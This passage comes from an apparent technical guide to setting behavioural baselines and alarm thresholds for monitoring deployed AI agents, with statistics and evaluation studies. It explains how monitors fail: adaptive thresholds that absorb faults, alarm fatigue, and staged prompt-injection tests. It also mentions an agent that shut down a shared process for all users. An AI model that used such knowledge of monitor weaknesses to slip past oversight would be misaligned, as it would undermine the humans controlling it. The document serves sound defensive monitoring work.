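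In one scenario, a support agent responds 40% more slowly after a logged model update and looks things up slightly less often, but uses the same credentials and network destinations. Hirschberg treats this as expected. In another, an agent starts using new access permissions two hours after a change to its instructions. The timing matches, but new instructions do not normally require new permissions, so he recommends investigating. The log therefore has to record what changed as well as when. Sharif's format has a category of signed records for such changes, including new code, updated components and changes of model version.

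A logged update can still make the agent worse. The team therefore needs to test the new version before accepting its behaviour as normal:

1. Before the release, record what will change, who approved it, and which features should move and in which direction. It is too easy to explain a change after seeing it.
2. Run the same test cases on the old and new versions, with the tools returning the same data to both. With 200 cases run five times each, there are 1,000 runs per version. If about 10% end in a refund, the difference between the two shares has a standard deviation of at most 1.3 percentage points. A rise of four points would be clear, but a rise of one point could easily go unnoticed.
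3. Give the new version part of the live work. If each version handles 200 conversations a day for four days, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.5 points. Late deliveries or a faulty product will affect both versions, so they should not distort the comparison.
4. Relearn the features that changed as predicted, using the new version's runs or, if there are too few, history from similar agents. Investigate any feature that changed unexpectedly before releasing the version to everyone.
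5. Carry over the remaining features, but give the old data less weight, because the tests could have missed a small change.

The table gives a reasonable first guess about which features to relearn, which the tests should then confirm or correct.

| Change | Likely to need relearning | May carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Tool order, steps per run, length of replies, and how much each feature varies | Customer records opened per conversation |
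| New instructions | Whatever the new text covers, such as refunds or escalations | Tool order in tasks that the text does not mention |
| New tool | Tool mix and tool order | Refund amounts, unless the tool issues refunds |
| New data feed or list of assets | Choice of assets, share of decisions that lead to a trade | Leverage, if it follows the user's risk setting |

Past updates can show how much weight to give the old data. Suppose the old version gave refunds in 10% of 4,000 conversations, and earlier updates that passed the tests still shifted the refund rate by about two percentage points. The formula for borrowing from peers then gives a κ of about 224, so the old record should count as 224 conversations with 22.4 refunds. If 48 of the new version's first 400 conversations end in a refund, the estimate is (22.4 + 48) / 624, or 11.3%. Counting all 4,000 old conversations in full would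 give 10.2%, although the new version's own rate is 12%.

The team needs to recalibrate the alarm threshold on fresh runs, because scores from the old version may not be exchangeable with scores from the new one. The trading agent will take about three weeks to produce those runs, and someone should review more of its decisions in the meantime. The team should also keep the old baseline in case the company goes back to the old version.

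### Detecting unannounced changes

Rerunning a fixed set of test cases every night is the most direct way to detect a change the model provider has not announced. But the tests do not cover everything the agent does in live use, so the team also needs to look for lasting changes in the agent's daily figures.

A standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which adds up deviations from the baseline over time. Because it combines several observations, it detects small shifts better than a chart that judges each one separately, as SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*, a software company's guide, explains. For the number of refunds per day, it works as follows:

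1. Subtract the baseline average from the day's number and divide by the standard deviation. Call the result *z*.
2. Subtract an allowance, *k*, which is usually half the smallest shift worth detecting.
3. Add the result to the previous day's sum. If the new sum is negative, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a limit, *h*.

In symbols, the sum on day *t* is

S(*t*) = max(0, S(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*)

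The example below uses a baseline of 40 refunds a day, a standard deviation of 6, a *k* of 0.5 and an *h* of 4.77.

| Day | Refunds | *z* | *z* − 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 49 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 37 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 52 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 49 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 46 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 43 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
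| 9 | 52 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |

The alarm goes off on the ninth day, though no single day was more than two standard deviations above the baseline. The last day the sum was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began, so the team knows which part of the deployment log to check first.

A second sum with the signs reversed detects falls. If the daily figures are independent and normally distributed, the two sums together raise a false alarm once every 370 days on average. They detect a shift of one standard deviation after about ten days. A rule that flags any day more than three standard deviations from the baseline has the same average time between false alarms but takes about 44 days to detect the same shift.

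The time to a false alarm varies widely around the average of 370 days. In a simulation by SigmaXL with the same *k* and the same average, half the false alarms came within 255 days. The average is also of little use for an agent that gets a new version every month. A better figure is the chance of a false alarm before the next version, which is at most about 8% here. *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026) makes a similar point about factories with short production runs, and recommends measures that stop at the end of the run.

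A new version may have a fault from the start, so the team can start the sum above zero to detect it sooner. Documentation for the statistics program JMP cites calculations from 1982 in which this head start sped up detection and had little effect when nothing was wrong.

### When the history is short

Ordinary CUSUM needs a reliable average and standard deviation, which a new agent or version does not have. A self-starting CUSUM, which Douglas Hawkins published in 1987, compares each value with all the earlier ones and allows for how few there are. *Self-Starting Multivariate Control Charts For Location And Scale* (Maboudou-Tchao and Hawkins, 2011) reports that self-starting methods give exact control of false alarms from the start.

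For normally distributed values, the calculation for the *n*th value has four steps:

1. Calculate the average and standard deviation of the previous *n* − 1 values.
2. Subtract that average from the new value, divide by that standard deviation and multiply by √((*n* − 1)/*n*).
3. Find how often a *t* distribution with *n* − 2 degrees of freedom would produce a lower result, and convert that share into the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
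4. Use this value as *z* in the CUSUM, then add the new observation to the history.

If the first five days bring 38, 44, 35, 42 and 41 refunds, their average is 40 and their standard deviation is 3.5. On the sixth day there are 52. The self-starting calculation gives a *z* of 2.1, less alarming than the 3.4 from a direct comparison, because it allows for the uncertainty in a spread estimated from only five days.

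The method includes every value in its average, even faulty ones, and this weakens it. If refunds rise permanently after five days, after another five days half the history comes from the faulty period and the gap between new values and the average has halved. The gap caused by a small early shift may therefore shrink before the sum reaches the limit, and the method does not detect a fault that was present on the first day. The team can reduce this problem by comparing the average with the test results or with similar agents.

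Many features are not normally distributed. Lombard and van Zyl (2017), in *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs*, use ranks instead of assuming normality. Their method works for any symmetric distribution but requires the feature's usual median to be specified. Refund amounts are too skewed for this method. *Nonparametric Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Detecting Arbitrary Distributional Changes* (2017) describes a self-starting CUSUM that estimates percentiles from the data as they arrive and does not assume symmetry.

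### Keeping the alarm rate constant

Another approach moves the threshold after every run so that the share of alarms stays near a target. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed for forecasts, does this with one line of arithmetic:

α(*t* + 1) = α(*t*) + γ × (α − err(*t*))

Here α is the target rate and α(*t*) is the rate used to set the threshold for run *t*. In a forecast, err(*t*) is 1 if the true value falls outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. In monitoring, it is 1 if the run raises an alarm and 0 otherwise. Each alarm lowers α(*t*), which makes the next alarm harder to trigger, and each quiet run raises it slightly. A larger step size γ makes the threshold adapt faster but also makes it less stable, so Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments.

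They tested the method on forecasts of how much share prices would move from day to day, with ranges meant to contain 90% of the results. With a fixed setting, the ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae missed that target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to it. Their main comparison used four shares on which the fixed method had clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined.

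Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run error rate approaches the target whatever the data look like. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it applies only on average over the whole stream. The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful. With a 1% target and a step size of 0.005, the error rate after *T* runs can differ from the target by up to 199/*T*. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point therefore takes 19,900 runs, which is 50 days for the customer-service agent and about four years for the trading agent.

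The same step size can stop alarms for long periods when the target rate is low. With a 1% target, each alarm lowers α(*t*) by 0.00495, while each quiet run raises it by only 0.00005. Three alarms in quick succession push it below zero, where the threshold is infinite. The next 97 runs then cannot raise an alarm, which lasts about six hours for the customer-service agent and nearly five days for the trading agent. A much smaller step avoids this but takes even longer to reach the target.

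A more basic difficulty is that errors mean different things in forecasting and monitoring. If too many share prices fall outside a forecast range, the range is too narrow and should be widened, but if an agent raises too many alarms, it may have a fault. Suppose a faulty update causes 5% of conversations to exceed a threshold that normally flags 1%, so alarms rise from 4 to 20 a day. The rule lowers α(*t*) towards 0.2%, and on average it makes nine tenths of that adjustment in about 90 conversations. The next day there are about four alarms again, even though the fault remains.

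Versions that adjust faster would absorb the fault into the baseline sooner. One safeguard is to monitor α(*t*) and treat a lasting fall as an alarm. Another is to count an alarm as an error only after a reviewer has found the run to be normal, though this delays updates to the threshold. The method best suits environmental changes that the agent did not cause, such as price movements for a trading agent.

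### Choosing thresholds by reward

Marín and Chaudhary's RiskGate chooses its thresholds with a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The options are seven or eight candidate thresholds. RiskGate uses a separate bandit for each combination of action (transaction or tool call) and customer type (standard or gold).

The bandit uses the threshold with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for thresholds it has seldom tried. The bonus is √2 × √(ln *W* / *w*), where *w* is the number of times the bandit has used that threshold and *W* is the total for all thresholds. Older results count for less, because RiskGate multiplies their weight by 0.999 after every round. If each run is one round, a result's weight halves after 693 runs, which is less than two days for the customer-service agent and about seven weeks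 for the trading agent.

With these settings, the bandit may never settle on a good threshold. The discount limits *W* to 1,000, or 125 per threshold if there are eight, which makes the bonus about 0.33. RiskGate rescales rewards to between 0 and 1, so the reward for a normal run is 0.714 if it passes and 0 if it triggers an alarm. The average reward per run is therefore only 0.03 lower for a threshold that flags 5% of normal runs than for one that flags 1%. This difference is so much smaller than the bonus that the bandit would use all eight thresholds almost equally often.

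The rewards are also questionable. Before rescaling, RiskGate gives +1.5 for a correct alarm, +0.5 for correctly letting a run pass, −1 for a missed problem and −2 for a false alarm. Marín and Chaudhary describe the heavier penalty for false alarms as cautious, though it favours letting runs pass, which is less cautious.

The rewards for correct decisions matter too. If the probability that an order is faulty is *p*, an alarm earns 1.5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, while letting the order pass earns 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p*. The alarm earns more only if *p* is above 50%. The two mistakes are equally bad, since each earns 2.5 less than the correct decision. The scoring is therefore less lopsided than the penalties alone suggest, but it is still not cautious.

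For the trading agent, the right alarm threshold depends on the order. If a faulty purchase would lose 2% of the portfolio and delaying a sound one would cost 0.05%, an alarm is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.05 / 2.05, or 2.4%. Under RiskGate's rewards, letting through a purchase with a 30% chance of being faulty would have a higher expected reward than raising an alarm. But if the order sells an asset whose price is falling, a delay could cost 1%, and the break-even probability rises to 33%. The company should therefore set separate rewards for orders that increase risk and orders that reduce it. The simplest scheme gives zero for a correct decision and subtracts the estimated loss for each mistake.

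Even with sensible rewards, the bandit needs outcomes to learn from. Marín and Chaudhary note that reliable verdicts may arrive hours or months after the decision. A missed problem that nobody discovers also looks like a correctly passed run, which makes loose thresholds seem better than they are. If one in 1,000 of the trading agent's decisions is faulty, a fault will occur once every 50 trading days. If the bandit uses eight thresholds equally often, each will encounter a fault only once every 400 trading days, so a person with a cost estimate will choose better than the bandit.

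### Thresholds that can only tighten

RiskGate also has an automatic controller that can tighten a threshold, leave it unchanged or stop the agent. The controller can never loosen a threshold, which prevents anyone from manipulating it into accepting worse behaviour. It tightens a threshold when an overall health score falls below 0.3, when a forecast shows the agent approaching a limit, or when the agent has crossed one. If the threshold is already as tight as the settings allow and the agent is still at a limit, the controller stops the agent.

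The disadvantage is that a temporary disturbance can tighten the threshold permanently. If the controller tightens the threshold by 10% after each bad week, seven bad weeks in two years will reduce it to less than half its original value, even if the agent recovered every time. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that the controller cannot correct excessive restrictions and leave that to people or to the bandit, which they describe as a slower route. But the bandit's formula doesn't limit how far the threshold can move between runs, so the bandit can't be relied on to limit loosening.

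Sparse data make the problem worse. Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop in which a group with little history gets a strict threshold, which blocks more of its activity. The system counts those blocks as anomalies, which then seem to justify keeping the threshold or tightening it. For example, if only eight conversations a day concern a new product, one unusual but legitimate request may start the loop. Customers who bought that product would then wait longer for refunds than other customers.

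A similar loop can occur when blocked runs are left out of the baseline. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, so it flags 2.3% of normal runs. If the team recalculates the baseline only from runs that passed, the highest scores are missing and the spread looks smaller. The new threshold flags 3.4% of normal runs. After several more updates, the rate levels off at about 4.2%, though the agent has not changed.

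To break these loops, the team should count a block as evidence of a problem only after a reviewer confirms it, and return the cleared runs to the baseline. For small groups, the team can also draw on the overall pattern until each group has enough data of its own.

### Who may loosen a threshold

Tightening a threshold automatically is reasonable because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed problem, except when the alarm is about an order that reduces risk. Loosening a threshold should require a person who can explain why the current one is wrong. If that person's performance targets depend on how much work the agent completes, they should not make the decision alone.

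| Decision | Who makes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten a threshold | Software, within set limits, with a notice to the owner | A measured departure from either baseline |
| Update the rolling baseline | Software, on a schedule | No open alarms among the runs that enter it |
| Replace the reference baseline | The baseline's owner | A known cause, test results for the new behaviour and a reviewed sample of live runs |
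| Loosen a threshold | The owner and someone from security or risk management | Reviewed alarms, fresh calibration runs and an estimate of the problems it would miss |
| Restart a stopped agent | The same two people | A cause that someone has found and fixed |

The alarms just above the current threshold are the most informative, because a looser threshold would remove them. If reviewers examine 50 of these and find no problem, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of such alarms are real. That may be good enough for refunds of £45, but not for access to customers' records. The trading agent may take months to produce 50 such alarms, so its owner will usually have to accept the false alarms for longer.

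A request to loosen a threshold should be short enough for a busy reviewer to check properly. It should state the old and new values, the reason, and the number of recent alarms that would disappear. The looser threshold should also expire after a month unless both people renew it. When the owner replaces a reference baseline, the team should keep the earlier ones and compare the agent with the first as well as the latest, so that small updates do not add up unnoticed.

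## Testing whether a baseline works

To find out whether a baseline works, the team has to try it on runs it already knows to be normal or faulty. The test needs both kinds, because a baseline that never raises an alarm would pass on normal runs alone, and one that always raises an alarm would pass on faulty runs alone.

### The test, step by step

1. Before the test, write down the features, the score, the threshold and what counts as a detection. If the team changes the threshold after seeing the results, it needs new runs to test the new one.
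2. Hold out later normal runs. For the customer-service agent, two weeks could build the baseline, the third could set the threshold and the fourth could test it. A random split would make the baseline look too good, because conversations about the same late delivery would end up on both sides.
3. Count the false alarms. At a 1% rate, the fourth week's 2,800 conversations should produce about 28, with a standard deviation of about five. Someone should read the flagged runs, since a few may be real problems.
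4. Insert harmless faults into copies of the held-out runs, on a test system. If the altered copy raises an alarm and the original does not, the fault caused the alarm.
5. Add unusual but legitimate events, such as a courier strike or a day of wild share prices. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, labelled such events in a simulated company network, so that every false alarm had a known cause.
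6. Record the share of faults detected and how long detection took.
7. Keep the altered runs out of the rolling baseline. Otherwise the faults will start to count as normal.
8. Repeat the test for each agent type, and again after a change of model, instructions or tools.

The table shows some faults that a team could insert.

| Fault | How to insert it safely | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | In 50 copied conversations, replace the refund-policy check with a different lookup | Share of altered conversations that raise an alarm |
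| Doubled refund rate | Build artificial days from past conversations, with twice the usual share of refunds | Days until the alarm |
| Oversized order | In a simulated market, multiply the trading agent's order by 2, 5 and 10 | Smallest order that reliably raises an alarm, and whether the alarm comes before the trade |

Test faults should vary in size, because almost any monitor will catch a huge one. The cumulative-sum alarm described earlier catches a jump from 40 to 80 refunds a day on the first day, but takes about six days on average to catch a rise from 40 to 48. If refunds average £25, the smaller rise costs about £1,300 in extra refunds before the alarm, compared with £1,000 for the larger one.

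The same fault takes longer to detect in an agent that runs less often. If the trading agent normally takes a certain action in two of its 20 daily decisions and that number doubles to four, the change would take about five or six trading days to detect.

Someone other than the baseline's designer should invent some of the faults, and only after the team has finalised the threshold. Canale wrote ten of the study's 26 attack types after finalising the detection rules. Rules with exceptions for known harmless activity caught 85% of attacks of the earlier types but only 22% of attacks of the later types. These were hand-written rules, not learned baselines, but a team that keeps adjusting its features until the known faults trigger an alarm could have the same problem.

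### What a small test cannot prove

A monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would still raise no alarms in 100 normal runs about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). A test of 100 normal runs without an alarm therefore rules out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A 3% rate would mean 12 false alarms a day for the customer-service agent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 normal runs without an alarm.

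Tests with few faults are just as uncertain. If the monitor catches 9 of 10 inserted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would catch runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Even if it catches 20 out of 20, the true share could still be 86%. These ranges apply only to faults like the ones in the test. Testing with fifty copies of the same wrong tool call gives good evidence of how well the monitor catches that call, but very little evidence of whether it would catch fraud.

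A new agent may have too few runs to set any aside for testing. The team can then leave out one run at a time, rebuild the baseline from the others and score the omitted run against it. This uses all the data without scoring a run against a baseline that contains it. But it can't show whether later runs will look different, so the team still needs to test those when it has them.

### Why most alarms can be false

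A monitor can perform well on both normal and faulty runs and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 is faulty, the monitor detects 90% of faulty runs, and 1% of normal runs raise an alarm. A million runs include 100 faulty ones, which produce 90 real alarms. The other 999,900 produce 9,999 false alarms. Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are real, a precision of about 0.9%.

In symbols, if *b* is the share of bad runs, *d* the share of them that the monitor detects and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

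precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The table keeps *d* at 90%.

| False-alarm rate | Precision if 1 run in 100 is bad | Precision if 1 run in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 47% |

When bad runs are rare, catching more of them barely raises precision, the share of flagged runs that are actually bad. With one bad run in 10,000 and a 1% false-alarm rate, catching every bad run would raise precision only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

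The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to overlook how rare something is when testing for it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a hypothetical small network with 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

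Axelsson expected operators to start ignoring alarms long before that point. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and other industrial plants suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. He also mentions old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

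The harm from low precision depends partly on how many alarms someone has to check. In the example with one bad run in 10,000, the customer-service agent has one bad conversation every 25 days and about 100 false alarms in that time. At ten minutes per alarm, finding one bad conversation takes about 19 hours of work, which is worthwhile only if the problem is serious. The trading agent has the same precision but only about one false alarm a week, which an owner can easily check.

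Axelsson acknowledged that his scenario may fit anomaly detection less well. He assumed that each intrusion affects a single event, but someone using a stolen account may behave abnormally for much longer. An agent may also behave abnormally for a long time after a faulty update. If the customer-service agent develops a lasting fault twice a year, and a cumulative-sum alarm on its daily refunds catches both faults and raises one false alarm a year, two thirds of its alarms are real. Baselines are therefore much better suited to finding lasting changes than to finding single bad runs.

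Good precision is also hard to prove. If one run in 10,000 is bad, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.009% for half the alarms to be real. Confirming such a rate takes about 33,000 normal runs without an alarm, which would take the customer-service agent 83 days and the trading agent more than six years.

### Evidence from simulations

MI9's synthetic scenarios and the *Recursive Governance* simulation provide little evidence on how different kinds of baseline compare. Canale's study compares several, though its non-human accounts are ordinary services and scheduled jobs, not AI agents. Canale's simulated company has 200 people, 23 services and about 415,000 logged events a day. Each detection method had 12 hours to learn what was normal before scoring began, and Canale repeated the simulation ten times.

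The individual baselines flagged amounts far from the average and anything new for a person, device, service or job, such as a first connection to another service. A method called an isolation forest summarised each hour of activity and looked for hours that differed from most others. A sequence model flagged any event that was not among the ten most likely to follow the previous two events.

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms per day | Attacks detected with at most ten false alarms a day |
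|---|---|---|---|
| Individual baselines | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Isolation forest on hourly activity | 36% | 270 | 3% |
| Sequence model | 58% | 14,000 | 4% |
| Rules and individual baselines combined, with frequent signals discounted | 62% | 30 | 49% |

The 317 daily false alarms from individual baselines amount to less than 0.1% of events, so a low rate per event can still mean a heavy workload for reviewers. The combined method worked better because it gave less weight to rules that fired often. For example, a rule that fired 90 times a day kept only a tenth of its original weight. The method then raised an alarm only if it found one strong signal or at least two weaker ones about the same person or service.

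Individual baselines caught 57% of the attacks involving people but 38% of those involving services and jobs. The two groups faced different attacks, so services aren't necessarily harder to baseline. Still, the gap suggests that a method's results for employees don't reliably predict its results for software.

The isolation forest used one model for all people, another for all services and so on, while each individual had its own baseline. The study therefore comes close to comparing individual and type-wide baselines, but the methods differ in too many other ways to show which kind works better. When Canale made some people far more active than others, the share of attacks that the isolation forest detected fell from 34% to 16%, as would be expected if a shared model fits a group less well when its members differ more.

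Canale did not vary the 12-hour learning period, so the results do not show how many false alarms a longer history would prevent. One experiment suggests a way to handle missing history. It compared the amount of data an account read from a table with what the account had previously read at the same hour. If there were fewer than five such hours, the software used the account's other hours, then its other tables, and finally other accounts that read the same table.

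Canale added baselines of this kind, for two databases and for copying between sites, to a more elaborate version of the combined method. The method then caught 29 of 39 data thefts that it had previously missed, and the new baselines added no false alarms. Versions that ignored the time of day caught 24 and raised false alarms during nightly backups. Canale designed these baselines after noticing the missed thefts, so the result is weaker evidence than a test on new attacks.

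Legitimate changes also caused false alarms. When the simulation included a new service, a reorganisation and a holiday, daily false alarms from the individual baselines rose from 317 to 393. Removing 30% of the identifiers that link events to people, devices and jobs raised daily false alarms to 512. Missing identifiers are a particular problem for agents, whose logs often don't show which agent acted.

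### Evidence from agents in a laboratory

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested a system that learns rules from an agent's normal tool calls. It works out which tools normally come before others and splits long runs into short sequences. A language model then summarises when each sequence is appropriate. For example, a clinic's agent can refer a patient to orthopaedics if the patient has mentioned knee pain. The system flags a run if the tools appear in an unfamiliar order, or if the order is familiar but the circumstances are wrong, such as when the agent refers a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

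Liu and colleagues built one agent for a clinic and one for company purchasing, and produced 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. The published figures imply that they tested each system on 300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, which lets us calculate the false-alarm rates below. "Without rules" means the same language model judged the runs without the learned rules.

| Agent and language model | Detected without rules | Detected with rules | False-alarm rate without rules | False-alarm rate with rules |
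|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 5% | 3% |
| Purchasing, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 86% | 5% | 1% |
| Purchasing, Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 71% | 1% | 22% |

The learned rules improved detection in all three cases, which suggests that knowing what behaviour is normal helps with transcript review. With Gemma, however, they produced far more false alarms. DeepSeek's precision in the clinic test was 97%, but half the test runs were abnormal. If only one run in 10,000 were abnormal, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 0.3%.

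The test leaves 1,000 normal runs per agent that the system could learn from, and Liu and colleagues do not report how it performs with 50. Splitting runs into short sequences should help with a new agent, because short sequences recur sooner than whole runs. When Liu and colleagues removed this step, precision on the clinic agent fell from 93% to 44% with one model and from 97% to 65% with another.

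*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) provides more direct evidence about short histories. The agent served simulated airline and retail customers and often failed without an error message, usually by stopping before finishing the task. The baseline came only from successful runs, and just 64 of the 660 runs succeeded. The table shows the chance that a failed run scores as more suspicious than a successful one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

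| What the monitor measured | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of transcript | 64% | 74% | 46% |
| Number of steps | 72% | 77% | 59% |
| Similarity of the text to successful runs | 55% | 69% | 61% |
| The model's internal activity | 79% | 78% | 79% |

Failed airline runs tended to be longer than successful ones, while failed retail runs were slightly shorter. A shared rule that treats long runs as suspicious would therefore be useful for airlines but slightly misleading for retail. Text similarity also worked better when applied to each kind of work separately. These results support separate baselines for different kinds of work, even within customer service.

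The best method measured the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes before choosing each action. A company can usually record these only if it runs the model itself. Asking another language model whether each run had succeeded did not work as a substitute. That model labelled 99% of the runs as failures, and its confidence did not help identify which ones had really failed.

An earlier set of runs contained only 21 successes. Text similarity and internal activity differed by 2.4 percentage points in that test, with confidence intervals about 20 points wide, so it was unclear which method was better. With 64 successes, the difference was clear. A few dozen normal runs may be enough to find a large difference between two methods, but 64 are too few to set a 1% false-alarm rate by ranking, which requires at least 99.

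The results also depended on which model played the simulated customer. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced that model, the figure for text similarity fell from 81% to 55%, while the figure for internal activity rose from 78% to 81%. A team that tests with simulated customers should therefore try at least two models in that role, because a text baseline may work only with one model's style of writing.

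About 90% of the runs in the main test failed, a rate far too high for a working agent. Precision would be low if failures were rare, so Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the scores to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace review.

### Evidence from real systems

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a system that a technology company was using to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers planted attacks, such as instructions hidden in a file that made the agent write its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 abnormal sequences, or 94%. This is better evidence than invented runs because the system was real, but the attacks were still staged. Liu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for this test and do not say how much history the rules needed.

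Canale tried the detection methods on 58 days of real sign-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by a test team. The individual baselines found 37% of 169 attacks but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the individual baselines, the isolation forest and the sequence model all found no attacks. Accounts signed in to unfamiliar machines so often that a first sign-in to a machine was poor evidence of an attack. The baselines had a week to learn before scoring began and kept learning afterwards, so the main problem was probably what they measured rather than a short history.

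Snowflake, a cloud data company, has published a review of 610 sessions of working agents that its detector had flagged in the company's internal data. The detector uses language models, rather than a learned baseline, to assess whether an agent's sequence of actions is dangerous. Google's two-layer service, by contrast, starts with a statistical filter.

| Result of review | Sessions |
|---|---|
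| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Possible detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised work | 561 |

The confirmed cases give a precision of 3.4%. If all 28 unresolved cases were real, precision would be 8.0%. Most false alarms were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake does not present these figures as the detector's accuracy in production, partly because the detector had selected the sessions reviewed. The review also can't show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed.

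Snowflake, in a separate account of its detector, describes a trial on about 12,000 runs by engineers' agents. The detector flagged three people, and reviewers confirmed one case, in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing ordinary development work. In another trial, with about 6,000 sessions by authorised security testers, the detector initially found risky activity by every tester but raised no alerts once it took their permissions into account. This suggests that checking permissions helps avoid false alarms, but it doesn't show how well the detector would catch a real attacker.

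Snowflake now checks about 18,000 internal runs a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or at most about 36. This type of detector checks each run without using statistics on the agent's past, so a company could use it on an agent's first day. For the same reason, its results can't show how much history a learned baseline needs.

No published field test seems to compare thresholds for individual agents, agent types and all agents together, or to measure how well a baseline works on newly deployed agents. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that limited history is a problem for their intrusion detector. They suggest producing harmless activity in a sandbox and reusing profiles from similar environments as possible remedies, but report no tests of either.

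A company with several established agents can make the comparison itself by hiding all but each agent's first 50 runs, as in the test of pooling. It would then set one threshold from those runs, one from other agents of the same type and one from all other agents. To compare the three fairly, it should adjust them on separate normal runs until their false-alarm rates match, then count the inserted faults each one catches. It should also report the unadjusted false-alarm rates, because the owner of a new agent would have no later runs to use for adjustment.

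Results for each agent matter more than the average. Suppose a single threshold for all agents flags 1%, or about four, of the 420 daily runs by the customer-service and trading agents. If all four come from the trading agent, a fifth of its decisions raise false alarms, and the threshold is probably too high to catch much in customer service.

### Signs of a badly set baseline

After launch, the pattern of alarms can reveal many mistakes, and a lack of alarms is one of the easiest signs to miss. If the customer-service agent should produce four false alarms a day, the probability of a day without any is about 2%, so two such days in a row are a good reason to test the alarm with a known fault. At the same 1% rate, the trading agent would have to go 20 trading days without an alarm before that was as surprising as one day without any in customer service.

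| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Far more alarms than intended from the first day | The threshold comes from the runs that built the baseline, or from rehearsals unlike live work | Recalibrate on separate live runs |
| No alarms for longer than chance would explain | Faulty calibration runs, tied scores or missing logs | Insert a known fault and read the highest-scoring calibration runs |
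| Alarms at the same time each week or month | The calibration period did not include that time | Add runs from it, or compare it only with similar periods |
| One agent raises most of its group's alarms | The agent type is too broad, or the agent has a fault | Read its flagged runs, then split the type if they are normal |
| One feature causes most alarms | The feature varies too much, or the threshold assumes a normal distribution for a skewed amount | Use ranks, or replace the feature |
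| Many agents raise alarms on the same day | Their shared model or a shared tool has changed | Rerun the test cases and check the deployment log |
| Alarms surge and then fade, though nobody fixed anything | The rolling baseline or an adaptive threshold has absorbed a fault | Compare with the reference baseline |
| Old test faults raise alarms but new ones do not | The team has tuned the monitor to its own tests | Have someone else write the next set |
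| Reviewers dismiss alarms within seconds | Precision is so low that they no longer expect to find anything | Raise the threshold, or require a second signal for minor problems |
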